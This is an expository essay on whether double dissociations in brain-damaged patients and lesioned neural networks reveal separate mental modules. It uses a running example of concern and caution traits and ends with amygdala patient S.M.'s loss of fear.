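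### Two resources that both traits share

Once a single resource is out of the running, it is tempting to conclude that concern has one resource and caution another. But both traits could depend on both resources. Let *u* be how readily a person notices other people's emotions, and let *v* be how well they learn from unpleasant experiences. Noticing distress matters most for concern, though people also learn from painful experience that teasing hurts. Caution comes mainly from having been cheated, though it helps to notice a hostile look. With invented weights:

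concern = 0.7*u* + 0.3*v*

caution = 0.3*u* + 0.7*v*

| | *u* | *v* | Concern | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ruth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Owen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

These are the scores that Ruth and Owen started with. They form a double dissociation and also pass Shallice's stricter test, since each person scores higher than the other on one trait. Yet neither *u* nor *v* belongs to only one trait. An engineer who wrote a concern term and a caution term into a reward function would have copied neither *u* nor *v*. In this example, *u* concerns perception and *v* concerns learning, so neither is a reward term.

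Shallice had argued that a double dissociation shows that at least one of the two abilities uses a module that the other does not. The philosopher of science Glymour (1994) disagreed in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, with a counterexample that has the same structure as the table. He imagined that naming either a rectangle or an oval normally uses the same two modules, but the first handles rectangles more easily and the second handles ovals more easily. Mild damage to the first module takes away the ability to name ovals, and mild damage to the second takes away the ability to name rectangles. We can still conclude from a double dissociation that one module is involved in one ability and a different module is involved in the other, but not that either ability could do without the other's module.

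An extreme dissociation doesn't help much either. If Ruth had no concern at all and perfect caution, that would refute the weights above, because with them losing all of *u* would lower caution to 0.7. But in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), the cognitive scientist Chater describes two tasks that share almost all their machinery, except that each also needs one tiny component of its own. If an injury destroys one of these components, the dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme. He compares this to food allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another the reverse, yet nobody concludes that people digest the two foods in separate systems. Ruth might have lost some small last link between recognising distress and minding it, while everything else that goes into concern also serves caution.

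Chater adds a case in which two tasks normally use every component equally, but people can compensate for different injuries in each. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. Someone who injures the legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. The same pattern could arise in social life. If Ruth reads faces badly, she can avoid being cheated by never lending money to strangers, but no rule will tell her that a friend is upset. If Owen forgets who has cheated him, he can still comfort the person in front of him. In everyone else, reading faces and remembering people might matter equally to both avoiding cheats and comforting others.

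### One quantity that raises one trait and lowers the other

The proof about *r* assumed that more of the resource never makes either score worse. That assumption is natural for memory but doubtful for caution. Suppose Ruth and Owen differ only in how friendly they expect strangers to be. Expecting friendliness makes a person warmer and less wary, so Ruth would be at the low end of a single scale and Owen at the high end. The neuroscientist Henson (2011) makes the general point in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that opposite patterns on two measures are no evidence against a single module if one measure may rise with the module's output while the other falls.

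Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already warned that a single process can produce a double dissociation, and they proposed a stronger pattern, the reversed association. It occurs when two scores rise together across some people or conditions and move in opposite directions across others. Mia scores 0.60 for concern and 0.50 for caution, which puts her below Owen on both tests, while Ruth and Owen differ in opposite directions. If expected friendliness were the only difference, Mia's lower concern would mean that she expects less friendliness than Owen does. She would then have to be at least as cautious as he is, but she is less cautious. No single quantity that always pushes each score in the same direction can account for all three people.

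So the person with no clear dissociation supplies the missing evidence. But the conclusion is still modest, because the second process could be something as ordinary as Mia being tired on the day of the tests.

In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij asked what else a reversed association reveals. They listed seven models, one with a single process and six with two. The six differ in whether the tasks share the processes and whether one process depends on the other. If researchers assume only that each process always affects performance on a given task in the same direction, a reversed association rules out only the single-process model.

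Dunn and Kirsner had also claimed that the two processes must be independent, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample in which one process falls as the other rises and a task depends on their sum. Suppose, for example, that concern requires both composure and attention to other people's feelings, and that attention *p* lowers composure by *p*², so that concern is *p* − *p*². Concern is then 0.16 when attention is 0.2, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.16 again when it is 0.8. Concern rises and then falls, although composure depends entirely on attention.

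Stricter assumptions exclude more of the models. Assuming that every relation runs in the same direction excludes all the models with dependent processes. One remaining model, however, has two independent processes that both serve both tasks, like *u* and *v* in the worked example. Even under the strictest assumptions in the analysis, therefore, a researcher cannot infer from the data that each task has its own separate part.

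### Damage to systems whose design is known

The two resources in the worked example are still parts in a sense. Chater and fellow cognitive scientist Giorgio Ganis wanted to show that a system with no parts can also produce a double dissociation. Shallice had said that in a convincing example, no single neuron should have much influence on the result before the damage, and the damage should not select neurons by a contrived rule. He thought a double dissociation was very unlikely in a distributed memory system that met both conditions.

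Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, describe a network that draws. It computes each number in a sequence from the two before it:

*x*(next) = λ × *x*(now) × (1 − *x*(before))

Plotting each number against the one before it gives a spiral when λ is less than 2 and a closed loop when λ is more than 2. The network spreads this calculation over groups of units, so each unit contributes only a little. Suppose it draws spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05. Damage that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections might multiply λ by 0.95. This lowers the loop setting to about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. Damage with the opposite balance might multiply λ by 1.05, leaving the network able to draw only loops.

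This doesn't contradict the proof about one resource, because the damage can raise or lower λ, and loops need a high value while spirals need a low one. It shows that this arrangement can arise from random-looking damage to a network that has no parts specialised for either task. Plaut later produced a double dissociation by damaging a network that had learned to read. If warmth and wariness were two modes of one social system, a chemical imbalance could push Ruth into one and Owen into the other.

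Ganis and Chater concede that one artificial example does not establish that networks in the brain commonly behave like this. They suggest checking whether people can do the two tasks simultaneously. Their network cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time, so if people can do both tasks at once, a system of that kind probably isn't responsible. A nurse can comfort a confused patient while keeping out of reach of his fists, which suggests that concern and caution are not mutually exclusive modes of one system. But being unable to do two tasks at once does not show that one system handles both, because the limit may be physical, as when someone tries to draw a loop and a spiral at once with the same hand.

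A double dissociation can also be misleading, in a different way, when the system does have parts. In a companion paper, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis lesioned a small circuit of the kind that stores one bit in a computer's memory. The circuit can either repeat a stream of a's and b's as they arrive or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. Nine lesions stopped it only from holding, five only from repeating, and sixteen from doing either. Reasoning as neuropsychologists would, Chater and Ganis then inferred a repeating module, a holding module and a switch that chooses between them.

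The circuit consists of seven simple logic gates and contains nothing like this. Its closest thing to a division is between gates that let input through and gates that store a value, and both jobs use both groups. The double dissociation had led them away from the most accurate description. Similarly, a person might have one part that takes in signals about other people and another that stores an impression of them, yet a researcher with many patients like Ruth and Owen would describe a concern module and a caution module.

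### What an unlimited supply of patients would reveal

Glymour also asked which designs of the mind a researcher could tell apart given unlimited patients. He assumed universality and subtraction, that an ability needs all of its normal pathways, and that every possible injury eventually turns up. Because the researcher can never be sure she has seen every pattern, he counted it as success if she at some point settles on the right design and never changes her mind again, even if she doesn't know she is right.

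Under these assumptions, patients can provide evidence against a proposed design. Take four abilities: concern for people one sees, concern for people one hears, caution towards people one sees, and caution towards people one hears. If all four pass through one shared module, nine of the fifteen conceivable patterns of loss can occur. Losing only concern for people one sees is not among them. If a patient shows this pattern, the researcher must reject the design with only a shared module and consider one in which that ability also needs a connection of its own. However, no patient could show whether the shared module is one unit or several that always work together.

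Then Glymour allowed partial damage, so that an injured module may lose its most demanding job and keep the others. The patient who was informative before no longer is, because all four abilities may depend on the shared module alone, with concern for people one sees as its hardest job. On these assumptions Glymour called the attempt to identify structure from deficits "hopeless", unless researchers already have strong knowledge of which abilities demand most from each module. He still saw value in neuropsychology, but thought its practitioners should put their effort into making a good case about these demands. That task is at least clear for memory and reading, since a long list is harder to remember than a short one. It is less clear what it would mean for concern to be more demanding than caution.

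### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts nearly all of these counterexamples but denies that they do much harm to the inference. He had already written on the subject with Max Coltheart in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003). He regards the inference as one to the best explanation, so the mere possibility of another explanation does not refute it. He remarks that people publish papers asking what double dissociations prove, but none called "Reaction times don't mean much". He answers Glymour that the method need not be guaranteed to find the right design, as long as evidence from patients can shift the balance of support between rival theories.

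After a missile injury to the brain, G.R. read "guilty" aloud as "hangman" and "daughter" as "sister". The leading theory was that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach a word's meaning. G.R.'s responses sounded nothing like the printed words but were related to them in meaning. When the psychologist John Marshall first heard of such errors, he called them impossible. They were powerful evidence because a specific theory had ruled them out. Chater, despite his objections, agrees that even a single dissociation can be a strong constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

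Ruth would be strong evidence in the same way against a theory that people become wary by first learning to care what others feel. For choosing among explanations of Ruth and Owen themselves, the useful evidence is whatever the explanations disagree about:

| Explanation | If Ruth's impairment became total | A person low on both traits |
|---|---|---|
| A separate part for each trait | Concern 0, caution 1 | Possible, with two injuries |
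| Two shared resources, with the weights above | Concern 0.3, caution 0.7 | Possible, with one severe injury |
| One expectation about strangers | Lowest concern, highest caution | Impossible |

Severe cases and people like Mia would therefore be more useful to an engineer than another pair like Ruth and Owen.

That is awkward for a field that prizes pure cases. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, complain that researchers looking for dissociations already assume the modules they are trying to find. In reading research, for example, those who expect separate modules look for patients in whom only one has failed, and set aside the others as impure. But rival theories disagree about which patients are pure, so the search for purer ones never ends. Similarly, someone who had already decided that concern and caution were separate might exclude Mia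 because she has a second problem, even though she is the only person who could rule out a single scale.

Researchers can assume modules in order to look for them without reasoning in a circle, because the evidence may still favor a rival theory. Patient K.F.'s results, for example, overturned a theory of memory. The reasoning becomes circular when researchers can discard any patient who doesn't fit. They can guard against this by setting the exclusion rules before they see the scores.

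Shallice defended the inference from double dissociations to separate subsystems on the grounds that it had worked. Iza and Konstenius give a version of this argument in *Theoretical Relevance of Neuropsychological Data for Connectionist Modelling*. A double dissociation has many possible explanations in theory, but researchers did well in practice by assuming damage to particular subsystems, apparently because some of the mind is modular in a broad sense. The argument is fair where other evidence can confirm the success, as studies of healthy people often have for memory and reading. It gives much less support to a division between concern and caution, which has no comparable record.

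### Whether the dissociation is there at all

So far Ruth's and Owen's scores have been exact, but real scores vary by chance. The conventional criteria for a dissociation consider only which side of the normal cut-off each score falls on. Suppose Ruth's true level is exactly at the cut-off on both tests, and chance is equally likely to move each score up or down, independently of the other. Half the time the two scores will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and a researcher will report a dissociation that isn't real.

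Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, measured such errors by Monte Carlo simulation, applying the criteria to large numbers of randomly generated cases. The conventional criteria produced many false dissociations in healthy people, and the error rate was very high for patients equally impaired on both tasks. Crawford and Garthwaite add the requirement that the gap between the patient's two standardised scores must be unusual compared with the gaps among healthy people. This kept the error rate low for healthy people and acceptable for the equally impaired patients. If Ruth is 1.7 standard deviations below average on concern and 1.6 below on caution, a cut-off of 1.64 makes her impaired on one and normal on the other. Her scores don't meet the added requirement, because they differ by only 0.1 standard deviations and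 many healthy people have a gap of a whole standard deviation between two such tests.

Another error arises because the comparison group is often small. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, object to the common practice of treating the mean and standard deviation of a small control sample as the true population values. Suppose five healthy volunteers average 100 on a concern test, with a standard deviation of 10, and Ruth scores 82. If those were the true population values, only about 3.6 per cent of healthy people would score that low. A *t*-test that allows for the uncertainty of estimating from five people gives about 8.8 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

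Even a sound test will mislead a researcher who applies it to many patients and publishes the most striking ones. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett present a network with a single route and a single mechanism that still appears to show double dissociations. They argue that these are the two tails of the bell curve of its performance. If 1,000 patients have the same damage to one system and the gaps between their two scores vary by chance along a bell curve, about 23 will be more than two standard deviations towards Ruth's pattern and about 23 towards Owen's. A researcher who picks one from each end can report a double dissociation. Retesting both patients with new questions would expose the error, because chance gaps tend to shrink while real ones persist. K.F.'s case is stronger because he showed the same pattern across several tests and his learning lasted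 for months.

Differences in difficulty can also explain a double dissociation when the two people take different tests. Almost every healthy adult would refuse to hand a stranger their bank card, so a test made of such questions detects only a severe loss of caution, while a finely graded concern questionnaire detects small losses of concern. Anyone with a mild loss of both will look like Ruth on this pair of tests, and like Owen on a pair with a crude test of concern and a sensitive test of caution. The proof about one resource covers only people who took the same tests, so it does not apply if one laboratory studies people like Ruth and another studies people like Owen, each with its own tests.

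Guarding against false dissociations can make researchers miss real ones. The neuropsychologist McIntosh notes in a 2021 talk, *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, that this error has received far less attention. In *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*, he proposes requiring only an unusual gap between the tasks, since a dissociation is logically no more than that. In his simulations, this rule detected more real dissociations and still produced few false ones. Real dissociations are easiest to miss in rare conditions, where a researcher may have one patient and a handful of controls. If such a patient shows no significant gap between concern and caution, that is only weak evidence that the two depend on the same thing.

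## Computer simulations: damaging networks whose structure is known

A neuropsychologist who infers two components from two patients never finds out for certain whether she was right. A researcher who damages a computer model she built can reason from its scores in the same way, then compare her conclusion with the model's known structure. The drawing network and the seven-gate memory circuit allowed this comparison, but Ganis and Chater designed both by hand to show that the inference can fail. A network trained on examples is a fairer test, because nobody has decided in advance how it will divide up the work.

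Most of these tests use connectionist networks. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until each input produces the right output. To lesion the network, the experimenter deletes some of the units or connections. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, point out that this requires few assumptions about what brain damage does, and that performance then declines gradually. They also distrust predictions about how a damaged network will behave unless someone has run the simulation, because so many units interact.

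### A reading network and two patients

Patients who misread words as G.R. did, saying "sister" for "daughter", have a disorder called deep dyslexia, and nearly all of them find abstract words harder to read than concrete ones. One patient, P.W., read 67 per cent of concrete words correctly but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. C.A.V. showed the opposite pattern, reading 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones, and Plaut and Shallice knew of no other patient like that. Together the two patients meet Shallice's stricter test, and a neuropsychologist could easily conclude that the brain has one system for abstract words and another for concrete ones.

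Plaut and Shallice trained a network to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. Thirty-two units representing the letters connect, through ten intermediate units, to 98 units that stand for features of meaning, such as "found on farms". Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units, and during training this loop learns to pull a slightly wrong pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. The meaning units then drive 61 units for speech sounds through similar layers.

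Following earlier theories, Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bed" has 16 features and "fact" has 4, and that damage to the letter connections keeps half of each word's features from switching on. The clean-up loop can still fill in the missing features of "bed" from the eight that remain, but the two left for "fact" may fit several words equally well.

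When the experimenters removed connections between the letters and the intermediate units, the network lost mainly abstract words, as the patient P.W. had. When they removed connections to the clean-up units, it lost mainly concrete words, which had come to depend on those units. This loss resembled that of the patient C.A.V.

Plaut analysed this result in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) and argued that the network has no component for either kind of word. Both kinds use the same connections to different degrees, much as concern and caution both draw on *u* and *v* in the example of Ruth and Owen. A neuropsychologist who examined the two damaged networks would correctly infer that the damage was in different places but would misjudge what those places do.

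### One lesion site, either deficit

Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size, and the differences between them made him doubt studies of single patients. Damage at each site usually had the effect described above. But Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), who re-examine his work in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that random damage at either site could produce either deficit.

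Malharin and colleagues suspected that the many layers of Plaut's network made a division of labour possible, so they built a simpler one. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to one another. It learned 80 words, 60 of them concrete. They trained ten such networks and copied each one ten times to simulate 100 patients. They then removed a random 10 per cent of one set of connections from every patient, and repeated this with 20 per cent and so on up to 80.

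Damage to the connections between letters and meanings hurt abstract words more than concrete words on average, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more, and the few exceptions were borderline cases with little damage.

The double dissociation at the letter connections rests on a loose criterion. Malharin and colleagues counted a network as having a concrete deficit if its output was further from the correct meaning for concrete words than for abstract words, by any margin. With 100 networks scattered around an average, some will meet this criterion just by being in the tails of the bell curve, a problem Juola and Plunkett warned about. Many of them would probably fail Crawford and Garthwaite's statistical tests.

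That makes the result a weaker match for P.W. and C.A.V., whose gaps were 54 and 19 percentage points. The average over 100 lesions is more informative than any pair of opposite cases. It showed that the connections among the meaning units had developed a specialized function, which is called partial modularity. Researchers who followed Caramazza's advice to study patients one at a time would miss this kind of regularity.

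### Dissociations that vanish as the network grows

Chater had argued against the inference from double dissociations, but in 1995 he and the computer scientist John Bullinaria reported simulations that partly support it. Bullinaria (2005) reviews and extends that work in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*.

Bullinaria and Chater trained networks on tasks in which most items follow a rule and a few break it. Reading aloud is similar, since "tint" and "dint" follow the usual pronunciation and "pint" does not. In a partly trained reading network, practice on "dint" improves "tint", while practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Training therefore gives items that follow the rule stronger support, and they withstand more damage. When Bullinaria and Chater deleted units, deleted connections, shrank all the connections or added random noise, the exceptions tended to fail first in every case.

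Small networks sometimes showed the opposite pattern too, with the rule-following items failing first, and together the two patterns made convincing double dissociations. In larger networks, the opposite pattern disappeared and only the single dissociation remained.

Bullinaria traces the difference to the size of each connection's contribution. In a small network, a unit that switches on when its inputs total more than zero might receive +9, −7 and +1, which make 3. If damage removes the +9, the total falls to −6 and the unit gives the wrong answer, so one connection can determine whether the network gets an item right. In a large network, the same total might come from a hundred inputs of about 0.03 each, and losing any one of them hardly matters. Bullinaria found many oversized contributions in networks with 30 intermediate units and very few in networks with 100. He warns that a simulation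 may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units to avoid this artefact.

If the finding also applies to social behaviour, some patients are more informative than others. Suppose one undivided system learns to help people who ask for help, with swindlers as rare exceptions. Damage would first destroy its ability to handle the exceptions, so a mildly impaired person would still be kind but would trust the wrong people, as Owen does, even though the system never had a separate part for caution. A person like Ruth, who has kept her caution and lost much of her concern, would be much harder to explain this way. An engineer should therefore put little weight on cases where only caution is lost.

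### What counts as a module

Bullinaria does not regard Plaut's network as a counterexample. The letter connections and the clean-up loop are different parts of the network that contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damage to them should produce opposite deficits. In his view, he and Plaut disagree only about whether to call those parts modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers would confuse each other less if they stopped using the word "module".

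The dispute matters more to a designer than Bullinaria allows. The clean-up loop may well qualify as a module, but it cleans up meanings of every kind. To make a machine read concrete words, a designer working only from C.A.V.'s case would build a concrete-word component, whereas one who could see inside the network would build a clean-up loop and give concrete words more features.

Bullinaria also found an exception to his general finding. He trained networks on 200 items that followed a rule and 20 irregular items that broke it, and showed them the irregular items more often. Frequent practice protects an item from damage much as regularity does. When the irregular items appeared roughly 30 times as often as the regular ones, the two effects nearly balanced, and he could produce a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network by choosing the kind and amount of damage.

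He says this requires a careful balance, but that the balance may arise naturally in language. People forget rare irregular words or start to treat them as regular, so the irregular words that survive tend to be common. He concludes that researchers must check case by case whether such a balance explains a real dissociation. He also admits that failing to find other counterexamples is weaker evidence than finding one would be.

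### Damage before learning and after it

The experimenters damaged all these networks after they had finished learning, so the networks model a stroke or surgery like H.M.'s. But Williams syndrome and, often, psychopathy begin early in life. Researchers who apply the logic of dissociations to such conditions assume that the rest of the mind developed as usual. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith named this assumption "residual normality" in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (2002), and complained that most researchers make it without arguing for it.

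Some researchers had argued that the history of a disorder doesn't matter. Nancy Jackson and Max Coltheart distinguished what is wrong with a person's mind now from how it came to be wrong. An adult who lost the ability to sound out new words and a child who never acquired it might now have the same fault, and a researcher could identify it with the same tests.

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith trained a network on the past tenses of 500 invented verbs modelled on English ones. Of these, 410 add "-ed", like "tame", and the rest are exceptions, like "hide" and "hid". The undamaged network got all 500 right and applied the rule correctly to 77 per cent of new verbs. The researchers damaged the network in the same ways either before or after training.

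| Kind of damage | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Regular verbs fall to about 90% only when 80% of connections are gone | Regular verbs fall to about 90% when 2.5% are gone |
| Adding noise to the intermediate units | No learning at a noise level of 0.2 | Some correct answers remain at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30% |

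Removing connections from a trained network destroys knowledge, but removing them before training only reduces the network's capacity to learn, and it can use the remaining capacity well. Noise does more harm when it is present from the start, because the network never receives a reliable version of what it should learn. Even where early and late damage seemed to produce similar deficits, the details differed. When removing connections had lowered scores on regular verbs equally, the network damaged early did worse on exceptions and better on new verbs than the one damaged late.

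In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, James McClelland and Gary Lupyan trained the same network under two early handicaps. In one version, they removed 80 per cent of the connections. In the other, they kept all the connections but erased the "-ed" ending from its training examples 60 per cent of the time, as if a child could not hear it.

| Network | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
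|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

This is a clear double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's stricter test, yet a single set of units handles both kinds of verb. The network that could not detect the ending had intact learning machinery. Byrnes's two people similarly share a reward formula but develop differently because different experiences trigger it. McClelland and Lupyan do not offer the network as a realistic model of any child, since a real hearing problem would also affect some of the exceptions.

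### When one route covers for another

The past-tense network has only one path from input to output, so it can't show what happens to a healthy part when its neighbour fails. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith therefore built a network with two routes. The direct route from input to output learns quickly but handles exceptions poorly. The other route passes through 20 intermediate units and can handle exceptions, though it learns more slowly. The researchers did not specify which verbs each route should learn.

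By the end of training, regular verbs nonetheless relied more on the direct route and exceptions more on the indirect one, though each route still contributed to both. The routes initially differed only in learning ability, so separate processes in adults need not come from separate parts present at birth.

Early damage changed that division. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith removed part of the indirect route before training, the direct route took over some of its work on exceptions. When they damaged the direct route, the indirect route took over more of the work on regular verbs. The surviving route did both jobs less well than two healthy routes would have. Recovered networks also suffered more from further damage, even when their scores had looked reasonable.

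Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith then compared this network with a version in which each route trains only on its own kind of verb, so residual normality holds by design. After early damage to the indirect route, both versions did well on regular verbs and badly on exceptions, so a researcher could not use the scores to tell which network she had. Inferring a healthy direct route from the good scores would be correct only for the version with fixed roles. In the other version, both routes had developed abnormally and were sharing the work. If the damage came after training, inferring a separate route from the spared verbs would be roughly right for both networks.

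So the meaning of the present scores depends on the history that Jackson and Coltheart wanted to set aside. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith list several circumstances in which residual normality would hold. The parts might be so different that none can do another's job. For example, a model of how infants reach for objects has one channel for where an object is and another for what it is, and knowing where an object is gives almost no information about what it is. The parts might compete so strongly that the winner shuts the others out, or they might become specialized before the disorder takes effect. Each part's job might be specified in advance. Limited resources could also prevent a part from taking on more work.

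They think the assumption is least likely to hold for narrow divisions, such as regular versus irregular verbs, and more plausible for broad ones, such as the cortex versus the structures beneath it. Byrnes's Steering Subsystem lies beneath the cortex. If a disorder weakened one of its innate drives, the learning machinery might still be normal, as it was in the network that couldn't detect verb endings, but what that machinery learned over twenty years would be abnormal. A researcher who tests an adult with such a disorder measures the result of that learning, and so cannot infer the original fault directly from the pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

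### The critics' reply

Christine Temple and Harald Clahsen rejected the whole approach in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002). They argued that no developmental disorder provides evidence for a fundamentally different mental organisation, and that existing evidence supports residual normality in both developmental and acquired disorders. They also denied that modular theories ignore development. On their account, a genetic blueprint may unfold over time, and some components may fail to appear in a disorder.

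Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Residual normality*, reply that they never claimed the assumption of residual normality is always false. They consider it unlikely but possible, and they want researchers to test it for each disorder and each ability. They object that "unfolding" explains little unless someone says what sets the timing and what makes it fail. They cite studies of infants aged eight and a half months as evidence against a fixed timetable. Babies who crawled did better than those who did not on several tasks, including one that involved looking to an adult for guidance. Babies who could not yet crawl but had used a baby walker did as well as the crawlers. This suggests that moving around brings on the other abilities, rather than both arriving on the same schedule. In a Chinese study, babies whose families restricted their movement developed the same abilities several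 months later.

The infant studies support the claim that experience shapes the order and timing of development. They provide little evidence about whether a child with a genetic disorder ends up with different mental parts, the point Temple and Clahsen disputed. Tests showing that a normal score arises in an abnormal way, as researchers reported for face recognition in Williams syndrome, would be better evidence.

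Other critics accepted the warning but found the simulations narrow. In a commentary printed with the article, the psychologist Richard Cooper noted that both networks have similar designs and learn by back-propagation, which adjusts every connection in proportion to its share of the error and so spreads work to whatever capacity remains. It is therefore not surprising that such networks compensate, and a brain that learns differently might compensate less.

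Gert Westermann and Denis Mareschal objected that a model of abnormal development must first be a good model of normal development. They pointed to a network that adds units as it learns, which Westermann had trained on German participles. It made the same kinds of mistakes as children and developed separate regions for regular and irregular forms. Lesions to those regions produced double dissociations like those of patients with a language disorder after brain damage. A neuropsychologist would have inferred the right parts from these dissociations, and would have been wrong only to call them innate, since they developed through experience.

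### A chip that runs three games

The true parts of a microprocessor are almost beyond dispute because engineers designed it, while those of a learned network are open to some argument. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

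Some transistors were essential to all three games, and the loss of others made no difference. Losing any transistor in a third group stopped one game but left the other two running. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation, which would imply that the chip contains a Donkey Kong part and a Space Invaders part.

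The chip that Jonas and Kording damaged in simulation has no transistors dedicated to particular games, which are stored outside it. Each transistor belongs to some general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and a game depends on it only if the game's program uses that circuit in a way that exposes the fault. The lesions were perfectly precise and could be repeated without limit, so neither chance nor imprecise damage explains the mistake of inferring that a transistor is specialized for one game. The mistake comes from treating the tasks that the experimenter chose as if they were the functions of the parts.

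Concern and caution may be the observer's categories, as in the example with *u* and *v*. The comparison with a processor is limited, though, because a processor runs whatever program someone loads into it, while evolution may well have shaped some brain circuits for particular social tasks. The chip shows that we could not distinguish these possibilities using lesions alone.

### Separate wiring and separate jobs

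Neuropsychologists often use anatomy to support inferences from behaviour. If two abilities break down separately and the brain has two distinct regions, it is natural to assign one ability to each region. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested to what extent distinct wiring guarantees distinct functions.

One simulation used a network with two halves of 100 units each. The units within a half all connect to one another, and the experimenters control how many connections run between the halves. Each half receives a different handwritten digit. The network must output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other if one is odd and one is even. Each half therefore needs to pass on only whether its digit is odd or even, and can specialise in reading its own digit.

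Béna and Goodman used three measures to test whether the halves had specialised. They retrained a small output stage to see whether a half could identify its own digit better than the other half's digit. They searched the trained network for the 5 per cent of connections that best recognised a given digit, and checked which half contained them. They also tested whether activity in a half stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed.

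Structural modularity, the degree to which connections stay within a group, has a standard measure called *Q*. If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist, then for this network

*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

A network in which everything connects to everything has *p* = 1 and *Q* = 0. Two halves with no connections between them have *Q* = 0.5, the maximum. With 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, *Q* is about 0.35, which most researchers would consider strongly modular, yet the halves showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49. At that point fewer than 1 per cent of the cross-connections existed, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible in each direction with 100 units on each side. The measure based on the best 5 per cent of connections rose earlier, but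 not substantially until *Q* passed about 0.4.

Béna and Goodman designed this tiny task by hand, so its thresholds should not be applied to a brain. The general finding still suggests that a region such as the amygdala may look distinct on a scan and have dense internal wiring while sharing its functions with the many regions it connects to. Béna and Goodman conclude that even a complete map of the brain's connections would not reveal its functional modules.

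Engineers who want a network with specialised parts need to do more than divide it into compartments. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's connections into clusters made it less accurate and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. Making groups of units compete for each input worked better. The groups came to respond to particular classes of input, and accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network. This resembles the strong competition that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith listed among the circumstances in which residual normality would hold.

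A designer can still write separate terms for concern and caution into a reward function. But a network trained on the total reward may use the same units for both, and damage to those units could then weaken the two motives together or, by bad luck, produce a pattern of deficits like Ruth's.

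## Amygdala damage in patients and monkeys

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied patients and monkeys to test whether the amygdala is a detector of social threat that a machine could have as a separate component. They have had to revise that idea after almost every result. The amygdala looks like such a detector because damage to it seems to remove caution and little else.

### What S.M. could not do

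The best-known patient is S.M., whose Urbach-Wiethe disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. In the 1990s researchers found that she could recognise people from photographs but could not tell when a face looked afraid. Patients with damage on only one side did not have this problem, according to *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995). Patients with damage on both sides also rate strangers as more approachable and trustworthy than healthy people do, according to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*. Both findings are consistent with the idea that the amygdala detects social threats.

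Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tested whether S.M. felt fear herself. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid both. In an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and reached for a tarantula until someone stopped her. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers through the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and poked one of them in the head. Ten frightening film clips entertained her, though she said most people would find them scary. Films meant to cause disgust, sadness or happiness had their usual effect.

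Over three months, a handheld computer also prompted her 156 times to rate how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. She gave six of them the lowest rating every time: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that her deficit is specific to fear. But guilt and shame are not fear, and they matter more than fear to anyone interested in concern for others. The team did not collect the same ratings from healthy people, so nobody can tell whether it is unusual to give guilt the lowest rating every time for three months.

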